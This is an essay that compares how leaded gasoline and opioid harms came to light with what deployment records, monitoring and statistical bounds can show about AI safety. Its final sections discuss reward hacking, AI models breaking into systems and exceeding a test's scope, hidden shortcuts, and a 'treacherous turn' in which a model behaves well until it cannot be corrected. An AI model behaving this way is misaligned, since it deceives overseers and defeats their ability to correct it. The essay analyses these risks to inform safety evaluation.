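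Lower exposure also made new studies of harm possible. In the late 1970s, 88% of American preschool children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers could hardly test whether 10 was safe. Once levels fell, they had enough children with little lead to use as controls and found harm at levels doctors had recently called normal. Federal health officials lowered the level they considered elevated from 40 micrograms in 1971 to 30 in 1975, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991.

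### What the studies needed

Population studies need large numbers of exposed people, especially when the outcome is rare. At the rates Hammond and Horn found, a 44-month study of 1,000 cigarette smokers and 1,000 non-smokers would have recorded about five lung cancer deaths among the smokers and probably one or none among the non-smokers, too small a difference to persuade many people to give up cigarettes.

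Population studies also need a comparison group with much less exposure. Only 17% of the British doctors were lifelong non-smokers, but that was enough for a comparison. If everyone had smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would have looked like a natural hazard of middle age, just as lead in the blood looked natural to Kehoe.

Researchers have to be able to measure the outcome in the same way for everyone. Deaths are the easiest to count, because governments already record them and few people dispute that they happened. IQ scores are more open to argument, which helped keep the dispute over Needleman's work going for fifteen years.

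Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so the cases that researchers counted in 1950 came from smoking that had begun before the Second World War, or even the First. A population study cannot protect its subjects from harm that has already occurred. More than 29,000 Americans died of lung cancer in 1956, while the cohort studies were still collecting data, and people who started smoking that year were still dying of it after 2000.

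Population studies also require funders who don't need a particular result. The Medical Research Council and two charities funded the British doctors study, according to Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004). The American Cancer Society relied on donations and unpaid volunteers, and the federal government ran the blood-lead survey.

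## How visible deaths discredited claims about opioids but not about lead

Sudden deaths can alarm the public within days, whereas population studies took years to reveal harm that no doctor would have noticed in a single patient. In 1924, newspapers around the world reported deaths among leaded gasoline workers, but the manufacturers were selling the product again less than two years later. Overdose deaths helped discredit the claim that opioids rarely addict patients, but only after about two decades.

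### Why leaded gasoline survived the Bayway deaths

Men making tetraethyl lead had been dying for a year before the disaster at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery. Kovarik counts seven deaths between September 1923 and the fall of 1924 at a General Motors plant in Dayton and a DuPont plant in New Jersey. Nobody outside the companies connected these deaths, which looked like unrelated industrial accidents. Bayway, where five men died, was just across the river from New York City. Some of the sick men were so violent that they were put in straitjackets, and some hallucinated winged insects and snatched at them. A county medical examiner called the district attorney, reporters learned of the investigation, and on October 27 the story made front pages around the world. Kovarik's figures for the three sites total at least 19 deaths, though *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, another of his accounts,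 gives at least 17.

New Jersey shut the refinery in early November, but a grand jury investigation ended in February 1925 without charges. By then the companies were explaining the deaths in a way that protected the product.

Company officials blamed the workers. A Bayway supervisor said that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors laboratory that had discovered the additive, told reporters that the men had ignored instructions. To show that brief contact was harmless, he poured the liquid over his hands and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute. Workers could hardly avoid exposure, because they had to open the reactors between stages of each batch and squeezed half-molten lead through grates with shovels and their boots. DuPont engineers who visited in September 1924 had found the precautions "grossly inadequate",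 but the company kept their report confidential.

The companies also said that drivers got too little lead to matter. Midgley pointed out that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted product for over a year with no reported illness. The *New York Times* agreed in an editorial that November, comparing the additive to explosives, which factories kept making although the work was dangerous. This argument separated a small number of heavily exposed workers from millions of lightly exposed motorists. Sparks (1926), in *Ethyl Gas*, an article in the Communist newspaper *The Daily Worker*, mocked it for valuing the car-owning public but not the immigrants who made the additive.

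Separating the two groups was reasonable, because a large dose can kill where a small one does nothing. But the lack of reported illness among motorists was weak evidence that the small dose was harmless, since nobody had looked for slow or mild effects.

The expert committee that the Surgeon General appointed after the May 1925 conference did investigate, but only briefly. It reviewed a study of garage and filling station workers in Dayton and Cincinnati. Some of them had damaged red blood cells but no obvious outward signs of lead poisoning. To estimate everyone else's exposure, the committee relied on a test by the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory. The laboratory could not find 70% of the lead in the exhaust and assumed it had stayed in the engine. Half of the rest was in the crankcase oil, leaving only about 15% to reach the street. But the engine had run for just 1,000 hours, and Kovarik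 argues that lead builds up inside an engine only at first. When independent researchers measured the air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the committee had estimated.

Finally, the makers claimed that nothing else could stop engine knock. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, and Frank Howard of Standard Oil told the federal conference that the industry could not give up "a gift from heaven" over a possible hazard. If nothing else worked, a ban would have meant worse engines and wasted oil for the whole country.

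The claim that lead had no substitutes was not true. Midgley himself had written in a 1922 paper that alcohol and benzene reduced knock. Standard Oil sold a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, and Howard wrote privately that it was too well established for Ethyl to replace. A week before the conference, the Commerce Department had published a report on the use of alcohol fuel in some two dozen countries. The organisers had planned to hear from people who had developed substitutes, but they decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope and ended the conference after one day. Alice Hamilton of Harvard told the head of research at General Motors that there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline. The committee never had to compare lead with any of the alternatives.

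Better arguments were only part of the reason the makers prevailed. According to *'Gift of God'*, a 1985 history of the controversy, officials and scientists were under pressure to play down the hazard to protect the growing oil and car industries.

The public then forgot the deaths. Joseph Leslie, a Bayway worker, lived in a psychiatric hospital until 1964, but only his wife and later his son knew. Other relatives believed that he had died in the accident. When companies went to court in 1974 over federal limits on lead in gasoline, none of the lawyers knew about the dispute in the 1920s.

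### From OxyContin's approval to the overdose epidemic

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin in 1995, and Purdue Pharma began selling it in January 1996. Each pill held a large dose of oxycodone and released it over twelve hours. According to the approved label, delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", but the label did not identify who believed this. But anyone who crushed or dissolved the pill got the whole dose at once (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*).

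Purdue built its sales campaign around the label claim and aimed it at family doctors, who had rarely prescribed strong opioids for long-term pain unrelated to cancer. OxyContin prescriptions rose from 316,786 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001. Annual revenue grew from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000 and $3.1 billion in 2010.

Local doctors were among the first to notice the harm. Art Van Zee, a physician in the coalfields of southwestern Virginia, saw addiction spreading among his patients and their families. By 2001 he was publicly calling for OxyContin to be withdrawn. The Drug Enforcement Administration asked medical examiners for records of deaths involving oxycodone and reported in 2002 that OxyContin may have played a part in 464 deaths over two years. Purdue could reply that most of these people had also taken other drugs.

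Gaps in death records made that reply hard to rebut. Medical examiners often recorded an overdose without naming the drug, and before 1999 the national coding system did not reliably distinguish between types of opioid. County officials could see that more people were dying but could not show which product had killed them.

The FDA changed OxyContin's label in 2001. The claim about abuse disappeared around that time, but Alpert and colleagues note that the new label also widened the market for long-term use. Total opioid prescribing kept rising until 2012, and the CDC, the federal public health agency, did not issue its guideline on chronic pain until 2016, twenty years after OxyContin's launch.

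Opioids killed 47,600 Americans in 2017, when the national death rate from all drug overdoses was eight times the 1983 rate. Annual overdose deaths peaked at more than 111,000 in 2023, according to Washington Examiner's *Overdose deaths fell to pre-pandemic levels in 2025, CDC says* (2026). CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 69,973, including 44,564 deaths involving opioids. In its August 2026 release, CDC (2026) estimated 67,798 overdose deaths for the year ending in March 2026, down 12.3% from the year before.

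Less prescribing is probably not the main reason overdose deaths have fallen recently. Opioids killed nearly as many people in 2025 as in 2017, although prescribing had been declining since 2012. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the CDC credits wider access to naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), more addiction treatment and changes in the illegal drug supply. The agency has not worked out how much each contributed, and deaths still rose in 430 counties.

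### States with triplicate prescription forms

Prescriptions and deaths rose together, but many other things changed in the United States after 1996. Because Purdue launched OxyContin everywhere at once, there was no obvious unexposed group for comparison. Alpert and colleagues found one in documents from lawsuits against the company.

In 1996 five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on a special triplicate form. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Even in 2001 only 57.6% of California's physicians had requested the forms, so the rest could not prescribe these drugs. Before OxyContin's launch, Purdue's market researchers found that doctors in triplicate states would hardly ever use it, and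 recommended promoting it only in the other states.

The study's design, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in death rates rather than the rates themselves:

effect = (change in deaths in the other states) − (change in deaths in the triplicate states)

This calculation removes permanent differences between the states and national trends that affect all states equally. It isolates the effect of greater exposure to OxyContin, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Nobody can observe that path, but overdose deaths moved in parallel in the two groups from 1983 to 1995. The triplicate states had higher death rates before the launch, but the other states overtook them within a few years.

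| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in the other states | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

The percentages compare the extra deaths with the number expected if the other states had been triplicate states. In 1996–2000 the other states' actual rate was 5.46 per 100,000. Subtracting the extra 1.29 leaves an expected rate of 4.17, and 1.29 is 31% of that. Over the whole period, Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths, and 45% fewer deaths from opioids, if they had required the forms in 1996.

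Sales followed the same division. In 2000 the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person, but almost the same amount of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that doctors could mostly prescribe without the triplicate form. If people in the other states had been in more pain, or their doctors had prescribed painkillers more freely in general, those states should have received more hydrocodone too.

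Two findings suggest that the lasting difference in overdose deaths came from where Purdue had concentrated its early marketing, rather than from caution that the forms had taught doctors. Indiana and Michigan had required triplicate forms but dropped them in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch. In 1995 their doctors prescribed as little oxycodone as those in the triplicate states, yet overdose deaths in the two states then rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never used the forms. All five triplicate states had also dropped their programs by 2004, and their deaths still grew slowly. The effect of the early marketing may have lasted because Purdue continued to send its sales staff to the doctors who already prescribed most.

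Alpert and colleagues had no state-by-state record of Purdue's spending at the launch, so they inferred the marketing gap from the company's plans and later data. Between 2013 and 2016, doctors in the other states received 44% to 71% more in OxyContin-related payments and gifts per resident than doctors in the five comparison states. Because five states is a small group, the researchers also checked whether the result could be a coincidence. They tried other groups of five, and none had such slow growth in deaths in all three periods.

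### How much of the epidemic prescribing explains

In 2018 a lawyer for Purdue blamed the opioid epidemic on doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and on people who supplied pills or street drugs illegally. Standard Oil had similarly blamed the men who died at Bayway for their own deaths.

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton offer a more serious alternative. They group overdoses with suicides and alcohol-related deaths as "deaths of despair", which they link to worsening economic and social conditions among Americans with little prospect of a better life. If despair drove overdoses, people might have turned to another drug had OxyContin never existed.

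Alpert and colleagues tested the despair explanation by looking at the other deaths of despair, suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths. These did not shift after 1996 as overdoses did, and adjusting for unemployment and economic shocks did not change the main result. They still allow that economic and cultural conditions may have caused a meaningful share of the deaths. Despair could also make a community more vulnerable once the pills arrive, so both explanations could be true.

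Recent deaths are harder to attribute to prescribing. According to CDC's *About Overdose Prevention*, about 69% of the people who died of overdoses in 2023 had taken synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl. But some users moved to illegal drugs from prescription painkillers. *Modeling the prescription opioid epidemic* (2017) cites estimates that as many as four in five new heroin users had previously abused prescription painkillers. These estimates do not show that most people who abused painkillers went on to heroin, or that doctors had prescribed the pills to those who did.

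Alpert and colleagues calculate that OxyContin's introduction accounts for 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate from 1996 to 2017. That figure is much less secure than the comparison between states, because the calculation applies the difference between two groups of states to the whole country and counts every later heroin or fentanyl death that followed from the early marketing. The evidence that marketing caused a large share of the deaths is strong, but nobody knows the exact share.

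### The SPACE trial

Death counts could show that opioids were dangerous, but not that they were a bad treatment. Surgeons accept some deaths when an operation helps enough people, and doctors could have reasoned the same way about relief from years of pain. The triplicate study did not measure that benefit. Krebs, Gravely and colleagues (2018) measured it in the SPACE trial, reported in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function*.

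Researchers recruited 240 patients from Veterans Affairs clinics around Minneapolis who had moderate to severe pain in the back, hip or knee despite taking painkillers. A computer randomly assigned each patient to opioids or to non-opioid drugs, starting with acetaminophen or anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen. A pharmacist adjusted the drugs over twelve months to suit each patient in both groups.

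| After 12 months | Opioids | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| How much pain interfered with life (0–10, lower is better) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Intensity of pain (0–10, lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Number of drug-related symptoms (0–19) | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the trial, opioids did not improve patients' ability to function any more than the comparison treatment did. The margin of error allowed for an advantage of at most half a point on the ten-point scale, and Krebs and colleagues had decided that a difference of less than one point would not matter to patients. People on opioids also had slightly more pain and twice as many side effects.

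Patients knew which drugs they were taking, which is usually a weakness. If they expected opioids to work better, though, that would have made opioids look more effective than they were. The trial was also limited because only 13% of the patients were women and it was too small to measure rare outcomes such as fatal overdoses.

The SPACE trial appeared 22 years after OxyContin went on sale. Earlier reviews had found no randomized trials of opioids that reported long-term effects on pain, function or quality of life. The difficulty of running such trials is a poor explanation for this gap, because SPACE needed only 240 patients and took three and a half years from first recruitment to last follow-up.

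A more likely reason is that no one who could have paid for such a trial earlier was required to. Purdue could sell OxyContin for chronic pain without one, and a disappointing result would have reduced sales. Short trials also had encouraging results. *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia*, a review of trials in back pain and osteoarthritis, found that opioids gave meaningful relief to about one extra patient in seven in trials averaging less than three weeks, but had no clear advantage in trials averaging about seven weeks. Doctors who saw patients improve in the first month had little reason to suspect that the benefit would fade.

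Krebs and colleagues observe that long-term opioid treatment had become standard without good data on its benefits or harms. Rising deaths made doctors question the treatment and gave people a reason to test it, although the deaths did not show that it was ineffective. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which did not sell opioids, paid for the trial.

### Harm after the correction

By the time officials and companies acted, many people were already dependent on opioids, and making pills harder to get or abuse did not end their dependence. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. Two studies that came before the triplicate study, and share some of its authors, found that heroin deaths then grew faster in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin. Fentanyl later contaminated the heroin supply, and from 2014 deaths from synthetic opioids rose much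 faster in states without triplicate forms.

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) disputes part of this account. Its more detailed sales data include generic oxycodone, which other companies sold in larger amounts than OxyContin after 2004. When generic oxycodone is taken into account, OxyContin exposure no longer predicts heroin deaths, and the reformulation has no overall effect on opioid deaths. The paper still describes OxyContin as essential in starting the crisis, and it finds that places with more oxycodone went on to have more heroin deaths. The disagreement is mostly about whether the reformulation made matters worse, which remains uncertain.

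Some pain patients were also harmed when doctors stopped their drugs too fast. The CDC's voluntary 2016 guideline advised doctors to avoid raising doses above the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day, or to carefully justify doing so. Some insurers, states and clinics treated this advice as a fixed limit, including for people who had taken higher doses for years. In April 2019 the FDA warned that sudden cuts had led to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, distress and suicide. The CDC issued a more flexible guideline in 2022.

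SPACE could not have justified those sudden cuts, because it excluded anyone already on long-term opioids. Evidence that opioids are a poor treatment to start does not show that stopping them abruptly is safe. If the trial had taken place in the late 1990s, far fewer people would have been on long-term opioids.

### When visible deaths overturn a safety claim

By most standards, the Bayway deaths were clearer evidence of harm than an opioid overdose. Anyone could count the dead men and trace their illness to one chemical in one building, which had operated for only about two months. The deaths still did not discredit leaded gasoline, largely because the makers' main claim was that it was safe for the public, and the victims were factory workers. More deaths at the refinery would not have shown how exhaust affected children living beside busy roads.

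| Condition | Refinery workers, 1924 | People breathing leaded exhaust | Opioid overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can count the victims | Yes | No, a child who loses a few IQ points looks healthy | Yes |
| Others can trace the cause | Yes | Only with blood tests and population studies | Partly, because many people took several drugs |
| Harm follows quickly | Yes, within weeks | No | Often not for years |
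| The maker cannot easily blame the victim | No, it called the men careless | Yes, since everyone has to breathe | No, it blamed abusers and bad doctors |
| The safety claim covers the victims | No | Yes | Yes for patients, but not clearly for other users |

The makers of leaded gasoline had promised to protect the people exposed to its exhaust, and nobody could accuse those people of misuse, but their injuries could not be seen without measurement. Refinery workers had visible injuries, but the makers could explain them away. No group of victims met all the conditions at once, so the claim that leaded gasoline was safe outlasted the deaths.

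Opioid overdoses did not meet all the conditions either. One study that Alpert and colleagues cite found an average of four years between first use and death, so a drug could sell for several years before most of its deaths occurred. Purdue could also distinguish its patients from the "abusers", much as the Ethyl Corporation had distinguished motorists from factory workers. That defence weakened as the deaths multiplied, because even a small share of them would have meant many dead patients. Deaths whose cause is hard to trace can therefore still discredit a safety claim, but only once there are a great many of them. From 1999 to about 2020, opioids killed almost 500,000 Americans.

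## What deployment records and visible failures could reveal about AI

Once an AI system is in use, people can count its failures, much as epidemiologists counted deaths among smokers. This method has worked best so far for driverless cars, because crashes are frequent, easy to count and can be compared with those of human drivers.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers on surface streets. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates that average drivers in the same places would have had 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. For crashes with serious injuries, the figures work out to about 3 instead of 58.

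Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crash reports it counted. Waymo raised the human crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be noticeably smaller, at about 74%.

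Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. The researchers had to read the description of every incident because companies had also reported minor ones, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because companies must report their crashes but not their miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

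The same cars did badly on freeways, where Waymo had begun carrying passengers in November 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May 2026. Waymo recalled the software, kept the cars off freeways, and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Between October 1 and November 6, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on November 6 and that within days three cars drove into lanes workers had closed with cones.

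On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already fixed that fault. The other concerned closed lanes and still had no fix at the end of November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

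The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the closed-lane incidents would not have counted as injury crashes anyway because they injured nobody. California acted on near misses, which injury counts exclude.

A company's repairs need checking too. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations came after that change, and federal regulators are now investigating whether it worked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven on earlier versions. The same difficulty applies to AI models, which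 developers replace even faster.

### What a clean record can prove

Waymo had 182 injury crashes to count. The failures that would matter most to a claim that alignment is solved, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, may never have happened. The developer's evidence would then be a long run of sessions without such a failure.

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its sessions and the sessions are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that could reasonably produce a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

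(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the formula's result the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

| Sessions without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion sessions |
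|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

After a million clean sessions, there could therefore still be about 3,000 failures in the next billion. The true number may well be zero, but the record cannot rule out 3,000. Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites earlier work which found that some systems have to be so reliable that nobody could run them without failure for long enough to prove it.

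A clean record is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If an examiner thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, 520 harmless answers should lower the examiner's estimate of the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same 520 answers should lower that estimate only to about 44%.

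Developers can sometimes learn more from each test than whether the model passed. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying if someone asks again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated this chance for each request in a small set, measured how the highest chances grew as the set got larger, and extrapolated. It used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This improves on 3/*n*, but both sets of requests came from the same source, and the forecast would not cover new kinds of requests.

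### A million copies of one model

The formula assumes independent sessions, but AI companies' results often break that assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' published results of zero or nearly zero. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts at each challenge, depending on its complexity. Neither number of attempts can simply be used as *n*, and a reported rate of 0% is even harder to interpret when the developer doesn't give the number of trials.

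Every copy of a model has the same weights, but the upper limit of 3/*n* would still hold for any number of copies if the recorded sessions were a random sample of all future use. Real sessions, however, come in clusters. Thousands of customers may run the model inside the same software, and a fault that depends on one feature of that software will appear in all of their sessions or in none. If a million sessions fall into 1,000 such clusters, there are only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000, or 3 million failures in a billion sessions.

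*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes dependence between runs with two unknowns: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. A record with no failures provides no information about the second, so an assessor has to assume its value.

Identical copies can also fail at the same moment. Human drivers misread traffic cones one at a time, but Waymo's whole fleet had the closed-lane fault. A developer would have many chances to notice and respond to 3,000 failures spread over a year, but none if a single event, such as a software update, set off all of them in one afternoon. However, one good repair fixes every copy, whereas human drivers can't all be corrected overnight.

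### Situations missing from the record

The five metropolitan areas in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so *n* is zero for driving in snow. The upper limit on the failure rate in snow therefore stays at 100%, however many more miles the cars drive in Phoenix.

Records of ordinary AI use have the same gap, and it covers the most important cases. Someone who asks a model to summarize a contract does not give it a real chance to take control of money or computers for itself, or to stop its developer from retraining it. A model that would take such a chance could have the same record over a billion sessions as one that would refuse. METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 treated weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence in the model's favour. That is fair evidence about ordinary use, but very little evidence about whether the model would take such a chance.

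Statistical methods for finding unknown failures do not fill the gap. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives developers a rule for when to stop testing, based on an upper limit on the chance of a previously unseen failure. In the simplest case, the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If that distribution never includes a real opportunity to seize resources, the limit does not cover what the model would do with one.

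Nobody should give a model a real opportunity to misbehave just to see what happens, so researchers have to stage one, and the model may recognize the test. But suppose a convincing test made a dangerous model misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one only 10%. By Kaur's calculation, a single trial without misbehavior would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one half as high. For rare and serious failures, a developer would do better to improve its staged tests than to wait for a longer deployment record.

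### What developers and incident databases record

Developers' records of how people use their models are the nearest thing AI has to the death registers that smoking researchers used. OpenAI published some findings from its records in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers took the opening of a real conversation, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. They used these counts to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then made the same count in real use to check the forecast.

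Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their simulation and the real product, which engineers could perhaps reduce.

Monitoring on this scale can catch misbehaviour that happens a few times in 100,000 conversations, but a failure that happens once in ten million would have had only about a 12% chance of appearing in the sample. The main sample also left out business customers, the programming interface that other companies build on, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Those are some of the settings where models are most likely to act for long periods without a person watching.

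Anthropic has searched more widely. There are four known break-ins by its models in about 481 million transcripts, or about one per 120 million. The true rate is higher if the AI reviewer missed any.

People outside the companies have much less evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists "piecemeal" incident databases, chat logs that are old or heavily summarized, and public testing. The databases mostly collect failures that someone noticed and reported. They don't record how often people used the systems, so they can't show a failure rate, just as a robotaxi company's crash reports can't show its crash rate if it doesn't publish its mileage. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the cause may be more dangerous AI, wider use or more press coverage. A failure that looks like ordinary good work, such as a shortcut hidden in a long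 computer program, is unlikely to get into a database.

Researchers have not made up for this lack of data. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in deployment, such as medicine, finance, persuasion or misinformation. Outsiders could do somewhat more with data that is already public. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using a public collection of chats, the results were weaker but still informative.

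### Deaths, cyberattacks and blaming the user

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative who had been talking to a chatbot died by suicide. In a case filed in March 2026, the plaintiff alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged a man to stage a mass attack in Miami and then to kill himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026). OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, face similar suits. After the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the company argued in court in November 2025 that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death.

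Standard Oil said much the same about the men who died making leaded gasoline in 1924. The comparison is fair when the company created the conditions it blames on the victim, as Standard Oil did at its refinery. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is using it for conversation, which is what the company built it for. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies' occasional disclosures about risk dealt almost entirely with malicious users rather than harm from ordinary commercial use.

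Sometimes, though, the user is to blame. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people had used Claude models for recruitment fraud, for writing malicious software and for running networks of fake social media accounts. A model that helps with these crimes is not behaving as its developer intended, but its help is not evidence that it has aims of its own, because the criminals chose the aims.

Other hacking incidents involved no criminal. A misconfigured exercise explains much of what happened in the four break-ins by Anthropic's models, but the set-up is harder to blame for Claude Mythos 5 going beyond the scope of AISI's test. Someone therefore has to check claims of "misuse" and "user error" case by case. A useful test is whether a person using the system as its maker advertised it could have suffered the same harm.

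Investigators of an AI failure often have a transcript of what the system did, an advantage the medical examiner in 1924 lacked. But a transcript cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have died by suicide anyway, and people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Ronald Fisher raised the same kind of objection about smokers. To answer it, researchers would need the companies' records to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little.

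Blame can also shift over time. Hayden Miller, the litigation lawyer who wrote the Bloomberg Law article, recalls that as late as 2012 most people blamed doctors for the harm from opioids, and that the large wave of cases against manufacturers and distributors came only after 2017. Even if courts decide that a chatbot caused a death, its developer could still say that the new training method did not exist when the older model was built. Visible deaths would make the public more sceptical of a claim that alignment is solved, but would not directly refute it.

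### Whether small failures would come before a catastrophe

If a badly misaligned AI system caused small, visible failures early on, society could learn from them, as it has with cars and aircraft. Otherwise, a deployment record with no visible failures might come just before a disaster.

The argument for expecting early warnings is that a system would need several abilities to hide. It would have to know that its aims were unwelcome, foresee that its developer would correct it, wait for a real opportunity and never slip in the meantime. These abilities would probably not all arrive at once, so earlier, less capable models should make attempts that fail. Wide use would help expose these attempts, since a model that misjudged its moment only once in a million sessions would still make a thousand premature attempts in a billion sessions. Jones and colleagues found that several bad behaviours,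 including taking steps to gain power, became more likely in a predictable way as the number of requests grew, which gives this view some support.

The argument against relying on deployment records is that a system with a goal its developer would not allow, and which understands that it can be retrained, has a reason to behave well until nobody can retrain it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The same goal would produce good behaviour while the system was weak and bad behaviour once it was strong, so its early record would be misleading as well as short. Observing many copies might not help, because copies with the same weights would tend to make the same judgment about when to wait. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects a test, thousands of tests may reveal little more than that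 strategy.

Developers could also remove the warnings by accident, because training models not to repeat the failures they see leaves unnoticed failures in place. In Google's damaged training run, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often, but there was no sign that it took fewer of them.

Current models fail often and visibly, which fits the first view. However, most of the known failures are shortcuts and overstepped instructions, and few look like failed attempts to gain power or avoid correction. These failures show that today's models are not reliably aligned, but not that a more capable model with worse aims would fail as visibly.

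Researchers could get better evidence by planting the same long-term aim in a series of increasingly capable models and recording how often each one acts on it before it has a good chance of success. If the more capable models kept making premature attempts, early warnings would look more likely. If premature attempts became rarer and the models then acted when the opportunity seemed real, the case for a treacherous turn would be much stronger. Evidence could also come from real use. Clumsy attempts at concealment in developers' logs would also make early warnings look more likely, as would forecasts from small deployments that held up in larger ones. Models behaving clearly worse whenever they believed that nobody was watching or that nobody could correct them would support a treacherous turn. A steady fall in small failures would not distinguish between the two possibilities, because both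 better alignment and better concealment would produce it.

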